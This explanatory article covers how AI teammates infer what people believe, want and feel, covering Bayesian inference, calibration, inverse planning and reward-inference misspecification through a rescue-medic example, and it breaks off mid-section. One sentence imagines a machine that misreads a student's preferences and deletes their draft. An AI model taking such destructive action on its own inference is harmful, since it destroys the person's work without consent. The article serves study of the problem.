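# How AI teammates infer what people believe, want and feel when cues are ambiguous or the situation is new

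## What does an AI teammate have to infer about the people it works with?

An AI teammate is an AI system that shares a task with people and adapts its actions or advice to them. It might be a robot that fetches tools for a mechanic, or a software agent that advises a rescue crew over the radio. To adapt, the system needs to estimate its partners' mental states, meaning what they believe, know, want, intend or feel. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the system has to infer them from cues (observable effects such as an action, an utterance, a facial movement or a heart rate).

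People routinely attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) describes how members of human teams keep track of what their colleagues know and do not know, which lets them anticipate a need before anyone voices it. Engineers want machines to do the same. This is the aim of the ASIST programme, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in *Using AI to Build Better Human-Machine Teams* (2019).

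### A medic walks past a door

In an invented example, a search-and-rescue crew is training in a mocked-up office building. An AI teammate follows the crew through helmet cameras, receives the radio traffic and can speak to each person through an earpiece. A thermal camera has shown it a casualty lying in a room halfway down a corridor. The crew's medic comes along the corridor and walks past the door of that room. The AI teammate must judge why, because the right response depends on the reason.

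The medic may believe that the room is empty, perhaps because a colleague reported it clear before the casualty crawled in. The AI teammate should correct this false belief. She may also have no opinion about the room, and then she needs the information but has no mistake to correct. Unlike a belief, knowledge has to be true. A medic who knows about the casualty needs no reminder, and one would distract her at a bad moment. Researchers who study people at work often treat this kind of knowledge as situation awareness, which Kolb and Feigh divide into three levels: where things are, what they mean for the task, and what will happen next. The medic might have the first level without the third if she knows that a man is lying in the room but doesn't realise that smoke will reach him in five minutes.

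A goal is the outcome a person wants, and an intention is the course of action they have chosen. Two medics can share the goal of saving as many casualties as possible while one intends to start with the nearest and the other with the worst injured. The AI teammate can use a medic's goal to decide which information is worth passing on, and can work out from her intention where she will be in a minute, and so whether to send the stretcher to this room or the stairwell.

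Emotions depend on beliefs and goals. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes ordinary observers as reasoning that an event combines with what a person already believed and wanted to produce an emotion, which then produces expressions and actions. When Ong and colleagues asked participants how a gambler felt after a gamble, the answers depended on both the sum won and how far it differed from the gamble's expected value. An observer who is wrong about what someone expected will therefore tend to be wrong about what she feels. Observers can also use emotions to infer beliefs, since surprise suggests that events didn't match what a person believed. If the AI teammate mentions the casualty and the medic looks startled, she probably had not known. Fear or distress might be a reason to change the tone of a message or alert a colleague.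 Ong and colleagues model what observers think about emotions, which may not be how emotions work, so a machine that copied the observers would also copy their mistakes.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and effort. An AI teammate can infer little from it about what the medic wants, but a good deal about how much she can take in. If her workload were high, the system would hold back routine messages, shorten urgent ones, or take over a job such as logging casualties.

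### Sally, Anne and the false-belief test

The best-known test of reasoning about beliefs is a short story acted out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Most children under four say the box, where the marble really is.

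Leslie (2000) points out that predicting Sally's search requires considering both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. An observer needs the desire to expect her to search at all, and the belief to avoid predicting that she will look in the box, where the marble actually is. The test works only if her belief is false, because otherwise an observer could answer correctly by reporting the marble's location without considering Sally at all. Like Sally, the medic who relies on an outdated "all clear" is acting on a false belief.

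*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that estimates where a person believes objects are and uses the estimate to decide what to tell her. In the paper's scenario, the person comes home to find that most objects have moved, walks quickly through the rooms with the robot following, and then wants to cook or clean. The robot keeps one map of where it has detected each object and another of where it thinks the person believes each object is. Whenever she comes into view, the robot estimates her position and the direction she is facing, fills in a likely route since it last saw her, and copies into the second map every object that would have been in her field of view along that route. It then lists the objects whose positions differ between the maps by more than a set distance. A language model picks out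 the ones that matter for her activity, and the robot tells her about them.

The method makes the strong assumption that everything in a person's field of view enters her beliefs. But a tired or overloaded medic can look straight at a casualty and not notice him. Gaps in the robot's own knowledge also cause errors, because it fills in the person's map from its own. Kolb and Feigh give an example from an earlier version of the system, set in a cooking game. A player put a plate down on a counter outside the robot's view. The robot still recorded the player as holding the plate, and it estimated that the player believed this too.

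Such estimates also have to be checked against what the person believes. In the household study, the person was a simulated character, so their exact beliefs were available from the simulator. With real players, Kolb and Feigh paused the game every 30 seconds, asked two multiple-choice questions about the kitchen, and treated the answers as the players' beliefs. The system's predictions agreed moderately with those answers. An AI teammate couldn't pause the work to ask such questions in a burning building, so it would have to infer the answers.

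### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to write down the step from cue to state:

P(state | cues) ∝ P(cues | state) × P(state)

The posterior is the probability the system assigns to each mental state after observing the cues, and it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood, P(cues | state), is the probability of those cues if the person were in that state, and it contains the system's whole theory of how people behave. The prior is the probability of the state before the system observes the cues. The hypothesis space is the set of mental states the system can consider.

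Suppose the AI teammate thinks the medic either does not know about the casualty, or knows and is on her way to someone in worse condition. Earlier exercises suggest priors of 0.4 and 0.6 for these two states. She walks past the door, which has a likelihood of 0.9 in either state. Multiplying each prior by 0.9 gives 0.36 and 0.54, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.4 and 0.6 again, so this cue does not change the probabilities. Then she chalks a mark on the door frame. Medics who know of a casualty do this half the time (0.5), and medics who do not know do it occasionally (0.1), for rooms they think are empty. Multiplying the priors by these likelihoods gives 0.04 and 0.30, so the probability that she knows rises to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 0.88.

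A system can learn the likelihoods from recordings of people or derive them from a model of how people plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives them from a planning model. Inverse planning means inferring goals and beliefs by asking which of them would have led a planning agent to the observed actions. The agent in the paper prefers efficient routes to its goal but doesn't always take the most efficient one. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the negative of the expected cost. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action for its goal. The agent almost always picks that action when β is high, but when β is zero it chooses at random, so every goal predicts the same behaviour and the posterior stays equal to the prior.

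Baker and colleagues inferred goals, and *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives the same rule for mental states in general. In both versions, the likelihood and the prior also depend on the environment, because the same action can be evidence for different mental states in different surroundings.

### Ambiguity and novelty

This inference can fail in two ways that look alike to an observer. In the first, the cue is ambiguous, meaning that it is about equally likely under two or more mental states, as the medic's walk past the door was. Baker and colleagues showed this in an experiment where 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. While the dot was rounding a wall, its path was essentially the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, and people gave the two similar probabilities. Once it took a step beyond the wall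 towards one of them, its goal was clear. In another version, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, so a dot that went the long way round seemed unlikely to be heading there.

The other failure occurs in novel situations, which the system's training data or model did not cover, so the model's links between evidence and states no longer hold. Machine-learning researchers call inputs from such situations out-of-distribution, meaning they come from different conditions than the training data. The medic scene can be novel in five ways.

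- A new person. This medic trained with another service, which teaches its staff to walk the whole corridor before treating anyone.
- A new task. Her job today is to count casualties, so walking past them is what she is supposed to do.
- A new setting. The rooms have glass fronts, and she can see who is inside from ten metres away without turning her head.
- A new type of cue. The crew has started using hand signals, or wearing heart-rate sensors, and the system has never had to connect these with what anyone thinks.
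- A mental state outside the hypothesis space. She believes that the floor of the room will not bear her weight, and nobody included beliefs about floors.

Each of these is a form of misspecification, a mismatch between the system's model of people and how they behave. Misspecification can also be present from the start. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) stress in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people often act from habit. A model that explains every action as efficient planning will infer a purpose behind a left turn that the medic made only out of habit.

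A missing hypothesis is hard to spot because the posterior adds up to 1 over whatever states the system considers. If the true reason is the floor, the AI teammate will still divide its confidence between "does not know" and "has someone more urgent". Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. A model that allows her only one fixed goal can explain this only by setting β low and treating her as erratic. A model that allows changing goals, or errands along the way, can explain it better. Success with a short list of hypotheses is therefore weak evidence about open-ended settings, and the Bayesian approach has proved itself in constrained environments with a limited set of possible beliefs and desires, according to *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*.

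When a cue is ambiguous, the system needs more evidence, which it can get by waiting for the next action, finding a cue that separates the candidate explanations, or asking. When the situation is new, more evidence of the same kind can make its estimate worse. Suppose that, in the example of the glass-fronted rooms, the system starts from even odds that the medic knows about the casualty. In ordinary buildings, a medic who does not turn her head is eight times as likely to be unaware as aware, and so is one who does not slow down. Treating the cues as independent, the system multiplies 8 by 8 and gets odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98% that she has missed him. But when the rooms have glass fronts, neither cue indicates whether she has seen him, so the probability should still be 50%. The system needs some sign that its model no longer fits, and then new data, a wider hypothesis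 space, or a cautious default until it has them.

### Checking whether the probabilities deserve trust

An AI teammate that acts on a probability needs that probability to be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the teammate is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

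The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose the AI teammate makes 100 judgements about medics. In 60 of them its confidence averages 0.9 and it is right 45 times, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. In the other 40 its confidence averages 0.6 and it is right 24 times, an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

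A system can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being able to tell one state from another. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) points out that random guessing with uniform confidence gives an ECE close to zero on a test set with equal numbers of each class. If half the medics in an exercise are unaware of the casualty, a system that always gives a 50% chance that a medic is unaware is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify which medics are unaware.

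The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Suppose three medics who were unaware received scores for "unaware" of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two who knew received 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an unaware medic with one who knew, and the unaware medic has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so both measures are needed. AUROC is also used to grade novelty detectors, with unfamiliar situations as the positive cases.

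A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of 1998 design with a 110-layer network from 2016. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older one's average confidence matched its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of large networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Calibration is easier to check for image classifiers because every test picture comes with a correct label. To check an inference about what the medic knew, someone has to ask her afterwards and rely on her memory.

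Guo and colleagues also tested ways of correcting calibration after training. On most datasets, adjusting a single number that makes all the confidences more or less extreme worked surprisingly well. Their methods rely on the assumption that the data used for the correction and the data encountered later come from the same distribution. That assumption may not hold for an AI teammate that was adjusted on last year's exercises and now works with a new crew in a new building.

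## Why can the same behaviour fit several mental states?

When the medic walks past the door, the AI teammate might consider three explanations: she is unaware of the casualty, on her way to a more urgent case, or fetching supplies. Suppose the priors estimated from earlier exercises are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. As in the earlier two-state calculation, walking past has a likelihood of 0.9 in every state, so observing it leaves these probabilities unchanged.

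Then she says over the radio, "Nothing in this corridor." Medics who are unaware of a casualty often say this (0.6), and the others hardly ever do (0.02).

| Mental state | Before the remark | Likelihood of the remark | Product | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the casualty | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.93 |
| Going to a more urgent case | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| Fetching supplies | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

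A cue helps distinguish two states only as far as the ratio of its likelihoods in them differs from 1. The result would therefore be the same if the remark were ten times rarer in every state (0.06, 0.002 and 0.002). The ratio for walking past is 1, and watching her pass another twenty doors would add nothing if the ratio were 1 at each of them. The remark is 30 times as likely if she is unaware as in either alternative, but it is equally likely in the two alternatives, so their odds stay at 5 to 2. The remark therefore helps the AI teammate decide whether to mention the casualty, but not whether to send a stretcher after her.

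The answer also depends on what the system assumes about how medics talk. A medic looking for a supply cupboard might say "nothing in this corridor" because she has not found one. If the likelihood of her saying this while fetching supplies were 0.3 instead of 0.02, the probability that she is unaware would be 0.72. The system could find out which is true by asking her a short question.

### A wrong belief, an unusual goal or a mistake

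Behaviour depends on a person's competence as well as her beliefs and goals. Suppose the medic spends two minutes bandaging a sprained wrist while a man in the next room is bleeding heavily. She may believe that the next room is empty. She may have an unusual goal, such as getting the patient with the sprained wrist ready to help her carry a stretcher. Or she may have known about the bleeding man and meant to treat him first, but under pressure mistakenly treated the patient in front of her. The AI teammate should tell her about the bleeding man in the first case, find her another helper in the second and remind her about him in the third.

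Relying less on one of these explanations means relying more on another. If a system gives the medic a low rationality parameter β, it can attribute the bandaging to error, but it must then treat everything else she does as weak evidence of what she wants. If β is high, it has to explain each odd act by an odd belief or goal.

A single β also treats all mistakes as random, whereas many human errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate how long a task will take helps,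 but assuming the wrong bias can lead to serious errors. An observer who thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Errors can even make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever her goal is, so her path does not reveal it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows where that reward is. This helps only an observer who knows she is an optimist.

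### Opposite wants can produce identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity goes. They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce the policy, π, which states what the person does in every situation:

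p(R) = π

An observer who knows the whole policy still cannot work out the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that yields the same policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

Suppose the medic always walks past closed doors and always treats a casualty she can see. Each pair below produces exactly this behaviour. The first is the sensible reading, and the others follow constructions in the paper.

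| Pair | What she wants | How she plans | What would "help" her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | As many survivors as possible | Reasonably, given what she knows | Telling her who is behind the door |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Anything or nothing |
| Greedy | A point for each thing she in fact does | Takes the action worth most now | Helping her walk past closed doors |
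| Anti-greedy | To avoid each thing she in fact does | Takes the action worth least now | Stopping her from doing what she does |
| Reversed | As few survivors as possible | As if she wanted the opposite | Hiding casualties from her |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that produces the policy must be at least roughly as complex as the policy, because a short program can compute the policy from the pair. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair, so these are among the simplest pairs available. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

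The sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to state the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

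This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The other steps depend on the choice of programming language, since an engineer could design one in which the sensible pair is the shortest. But the engineer would already have to know the right answer to design such a language.

More data would not solve the problem either, because it remains even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. Other ambiguities in this kind of inference are milder. For instance, doubling every reward does not change what the person prefers, and watching an ideally rational person in enough different environments can separate goals that look alike in one of them.

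### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a machine needs such assumptions too. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are plausible and what behaviour counts as roughly rational.

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the strange pairs in the table. The assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-greedy and reversed pairs. The assumption that what people want affects what they do rules out the indifferent pair. The greedy pair is ruled out if wants mostly concern outcomes, such as who survives, rather than the movements that lead to them. In Bayes' rule, these assumptions belong in the prior and the likelihoods. The calculation about the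 medic's remark relied on several of them implicitly.

These assumptions do not settle finer questions, such as whether the medic is careless or badly informed. They also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so engineers may build in assumptions that do not suit the crew.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn people's biases from data with only a few assumptions. They simulated people moving through small grid mazes where some squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, and five had a systematic bias, such as overconfidence or planning only a few steps ahead. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors. A neural network had to learn how each simulated person planned and what they wanted.

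The network relied on the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar mazes. One version also received 7,000 mazes for which the person's rewards were known. Another received no known rewards, but started out as an imitation of a perfect planner, on the assumption that people are not far from perfect. To score a method, Shah and colleagues let a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward it collected. These are the averages over all twelve simulated people:

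| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner without either aid | 2.6% |

The last row supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The network without either aid learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards in place, it predicted the perfect planner's next action better than any other method. It was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. An AI teammate could likewise predict a medic's movements well but be wrong about the reasons for them.

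Shah and colleagues were cautious about learning biases, because a neural network only approximates planning. When they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the perfect planner, compared with about 87% and 86% for the two learned versions. Although the exact calculation assumes a nearly perfect planner, it scored at least 87% for every simulated person who was biased but made no random errors. But it scored only 8.7% for one whose only fault was random error, and its average across all twelve simulated people was 71.9%, below both learned versions. The better choice therefore depends on how erratic real people are, which simulations can't show. Shah and colleagues also consider it a strong assumption that one planner applies across tasks, since real people may have different biases in different tasks.

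### How accurate are people?

In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure what they called empathic accuracy, or how well one person infers another's thoughts and feelings. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*. Researchers film a person, the target, in a conversation or an interview. The target then watches the recording and reports what they were thinking or feeling at certain moments. Another person, the perceiver, watches the same recording, paused at the same moments, and writes down a guess each time. Independent coders rate how closely each guess matches the target's report on a three- or four-point scale. The perceiver's score is the share of available points earned. With ten guesses worth up to two points each, a perceiver could score 20% with two full matches or four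 partial ones.

In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said the average empathic accuracy score is about 20% for strangers, 30% for close friends, and the same or slightly higher for married couples. People who know only the general theme of the conversation and rely on stereotypes score about 5%. Hardly anyone scores above 60%. But couples do not always do better than strangers. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned an average of 20.33% of the points for inferring their partners' thoughts.

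Scores can be lower still when the target is unfamiliar. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of men who had grown up in the Middle East. The students earned 9% of the points on average. Those who drew more on stereotypes did better, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suspect the students' stereotypes were milder than expected. A stereotype acts as a prior about a group, so it can help only to the extent that it is accurate.

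The target's words were a more useful cue than their visible behaviour. Hodges and Kezer describe earlier experiments in which people who only heard the target did about as well as those who also saw the video. People who read a transcript did worse, but still better than those who watched without intelligible sound. This fits the medic example, where a spoken remark distinguished between explanations that her movements left open.

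People may score low on the test but still be reasonably good at everyday mind-reading, because the test requires them to infer the content of a passing thought, which is far more specific than whether a medic knows about a casualty. However, people miss much of a thought's content even when they have the target's voice, face and words to go on.

### Weak clues in a team

People also make poor use of suggestive but inconclusive evidence. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, analysed an online experiment in which 145 people, in teams of five, tried to identify an art thief from five suspects. Each person received one clue that the whole team shared and one private clue, and the answer was obvious to anyone who had all the clues. Team members had five minutes to exchange clues by text chat, but each could write only to certain teammates. Each person then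 named a culprit, and 66.2% were right.

For each participant, Westby and Riedl ran a program that received the same clues and messages. It used Bayesian inference to estimate what the participant and each of their chat partners believed about each suspect, then combined these estimates into an answer. At its best settings, the program was right 77.2% of the time, but this may overstate its accuracy because Westby and Riedl chose those settings using data from the same experiment. The gap between the program and the participants was widest for people with many chat partners, who had access to more clues but did worse.

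Westby and Riedl gave each type of message a weight to see where people lost information. Weights above 1 raise a suspect's probability, and weights below 1 lower it. For "maybe yes", a weight of 1.95 gave the best performance, but 1.45 fitted people's decisions best. Two such hints would raise a suspect from 20% to 49% at a weight of 1.95, but only to 34% at 1.45, ignoring an adjustment the program makes for surprising messages.

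Westby and Riedl report that people also undervalued "maybe no", but the evidence is weaker than for "maybe yes" because their figures conflict. Their results table gives a weight of 1 for people, which means ignoring the hint, and 0.85 for best performance. Their text gives 0.05 for people and 0.9 for best performance. A weight of 0.05 would mean that people treated a mild doubt as near proof of innocence.

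The program also had an easier job than an AI teammate would, because researchers coded the messages by hand and dropped any whose meaning was unclear. In a further simulation, each program passed on the message that would best align a teammate's estimated beliefs with those of its own participant. The accuracy of the programs' answers rose to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% when they picked messages at random. No person received the extra messages, and real teammates might have given them too little weight as well.

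### Human judgement as the answer key

To train or test a system, developers need ground truth, the answers they treat as correct. For mental states, they often get these answers by asking outside observers to label recordings or texts. A system trained on such labels learns to predict what observers would say about a person, including the errors that observers share.

In customer service, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares the emotions that participants reported with the labels that three outside annotators chose. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The annotators sometimes labelled messages as neutral when the participants who wrote them reported being annoyed. A system that reproduced the annotators' labels would get a perfect score when tested against them, but would miss the same annoyed customers.

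Adding more annotators reduces random error, but it doesn't correct an assumption they all share. Westby and Riedl describe a common one, which is that people tend to credit others with knowledge they have themselves. Instructors reviewing the exercise know there is a casualty in the room, and they may agree that the medic knew too. Developers also can't easily recruit annotators who are unusually good at inferring thoughts, since Hodges and colleagues found only limited evidence that some people are consistently better at it than others.

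The person's own report is usually a better standard, but people may forget, misjudge or tidy up what they felt, and *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can verify such reports from outside. The choice of measure also matters. Some researchers ask perceivers to rate continuously how positive or negative a target feels. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that compared these scores with scores from Ickes's method, and it found no correlation between them.

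For some mental states, researchers can set the correct answer in advance. Westby and Riedl knew which clues each participant had received. The organisers of a rescue exercise could inform only half the medics about the casualty, then test whether the AI teammate can tell the two groups apart. This works for knowledge and assigned goals, but not for feelings. When a cue is ambiguous, the labels should reflect that. If a hundred medics walk past the door and thirty are unaware of the casualty, the correct answer from that cue alone is a 30% chance that a medic is unaware. A system that confidently picks one explanation should lose marks even when it happens to be right.

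## What goes wrong in a new situation, and can the system notice?

The medic stops at the door of the room where the casualty is lying and says over the radio, "Leave this one." She has seen that the floor is about to give way and wants nobody to go in. The AI teammate starts from the same three explanations and priors as before: 0.3 that she is unaware of the casualty, 0.5 that she is going to a more urgent case and 0.2 that she is fetching supplies. None of these explanations involves an unsafe room.

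The system still has to assign the remark a likelihood under each explanation it has. A medic with a more urgent case might well say it (0.10), one who is unaware of the casualty rarely would (0.02), and one who is fetching supplies almost never would (0.01). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.050, 0.006 and 0.002, in that order, which add up to 0.058. Dividing 0.050 by that sum gives "more urgent case" a probability of 0.86. An AI teammate that acted on this result might send the next free crew into the room.

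Suppose the developers had listed "room unsafe" with a prior of 0.05 and multiplied the other priors by 0.95 so that the total stayed at 1. Medics who find an unsafe room usually say something like "leave this one" (probability 0.8). Multiplying 0.05 by 0.8 gives 0.040 for the new explanation, which raises the sum over all explanations to 0.095.

| Mental state | Likelihood of the remark | Posterior with three states | Posterior with "room unsafe" added |
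|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the casualty | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Going to a more urgent case | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Fetching supplies | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Room unsafe | 0.8 | not listed | 0.42 |

A 42% chance that the floor is unsafe justifies holding the crew back. The first calculation did not show this risk because its last step divides by the sum of the products, no matter how small that sum is.

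The system could check the size of the sum before dividing by it. The whole model gave "leave this one" a probability of only 0.058, compared with 0.194 for the earlier remark, "Nothing in this corridor." But a low probability doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong. If the medic reads out a patient's name and blood pressure, almost any model will give that exact sentence a tiny probability. The system needs a baseline for comparison, such as the probability of the same remark from someone whose behaviour has nothing to do with the listed reasons.

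### How wrong can a model of people be?

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Every such method relies on a behavioural model, which corresponds to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. No behavioural model is exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward function.

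Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two contrasting results in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by a few numbers and measure the inference error as the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers. They measure the modelling error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

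The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push a lever. For any limit on the error in the system's model of human behaviour, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every situation but whose reward the system infers with a squared error of more than half the maximum possible. Unrepresentative data doesn't explain this error, because the recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take.

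An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. Someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the system tries to infer from the setting whether they prefer low or high ones. It sees a setting of 0.7 and infers that they prefer high settings. Real people behave as the system's model assumes, except that those with an extreme preference for low settings are a billion times more likely to choose a setting in a tiny range around 0.7 than the model predicts. The range is so narrow that even these people rarely choose a setting in it, so the model is almost perfect on average. But a setting in that range is strong evidence that the person prefers low settings, the opposite of what the system inferred. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the model would have to be wrong exactly where the recorded data happen to fall.

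Their encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one of the numbers describing the reward rises, the probability of any given action may climb to a single peak and then fall, but it may not fall and then climb again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this assumption the following bound holds:

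expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average modelling error

Here c measures how sharply the curve bends around its peak, and the average covers only situations the person actually gets into. Halving the modelling error therefore halves the upper bound on the reward error, so a more accurate model of the person's psychology leads to better inference.

The assumption can fail in ordinary settings, such as a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe. They warn that someone who relied on the bound there could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

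Even where the bound holds, it may be loose. One bias the paper covers is being wrong about what one's actions will lead to. For this bias, the upper limit on the modelling error grows with 1 / (1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. This term is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. For people who plan far ahead, and so have a γ close to 1, the guarantee could be too weak to be of much use.

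The experiments were more reassuring than the theory. In small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a larger one beyond patches of lava, with a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others were short-sighted. In another test, ten real people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled games, then gave the system a series of human models increasingly close to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the models improved, and no small modelling error produced a terrible result. However, the unknown reward in each test was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, and a medic's priorities are harder to summarise.

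*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) assumes unlimited data and examines which modelling errors a method can tolerate and still infer a reward function as good as the true one. The weaker of its two standards requires the same behaviour to be best under both reward functions. The stronger one requires both functions to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

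A system that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no modelling errors under either standard. A system that uses the choice rule with the rationality parameter β tolerates, under the weaker standard, anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often. Under the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β.

Almost no behavioural model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to. The medic at the door is an example of the second error. She stays out because she expects the floor to collapse if she steps inside, but the AI teammate expects that she would reach the casualty, so it may conclude that she does not much want to save him. Skalse and Abate add that their standards require an exact match, and that slightly wrong settings would presumably still lead to a similar reward.

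Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that hope in their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by measuring the size of the errors. They conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. If one medic values each survivor at +0.01 and another at −0.01, the numbers are close, but the medics want opposite things. Values of 1 and 100 are far apart but imply the same preferences. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open how often log-concavity holds.

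The objection about distance seems right, since an AI teammate acts on the ranking, not the numbers. But the experiments with the landing game still show that large errors need not occur. The two groups differ mainly over what counts as reassurance. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function, while Hong and colleagues accept good average behaviour under an assumption that often holds.

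In *Human irrationality*, the type of bias a simulated person had affected how accurately the system inferred their reward, but wrongly treating everyone as nearly rational, with β fixed at 10, reduced accuracy far more. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a poor reward at the bottom of a grid because she could not see as far as the better one at the top. The paper explains that the system overestimated the bottom reward because a nearly rational person would take this route only if that reward were not much worse than the top one.

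Developers cannot use any of these results to predict how badly a particular system will misread a particular crew. A system that can detect a poor fit with its crew while it is working would depend less on such predictions.

### Using β to measure the fit

The choice rule introduced with inverse planning also offers a way to recognise a poor fit:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × action value)

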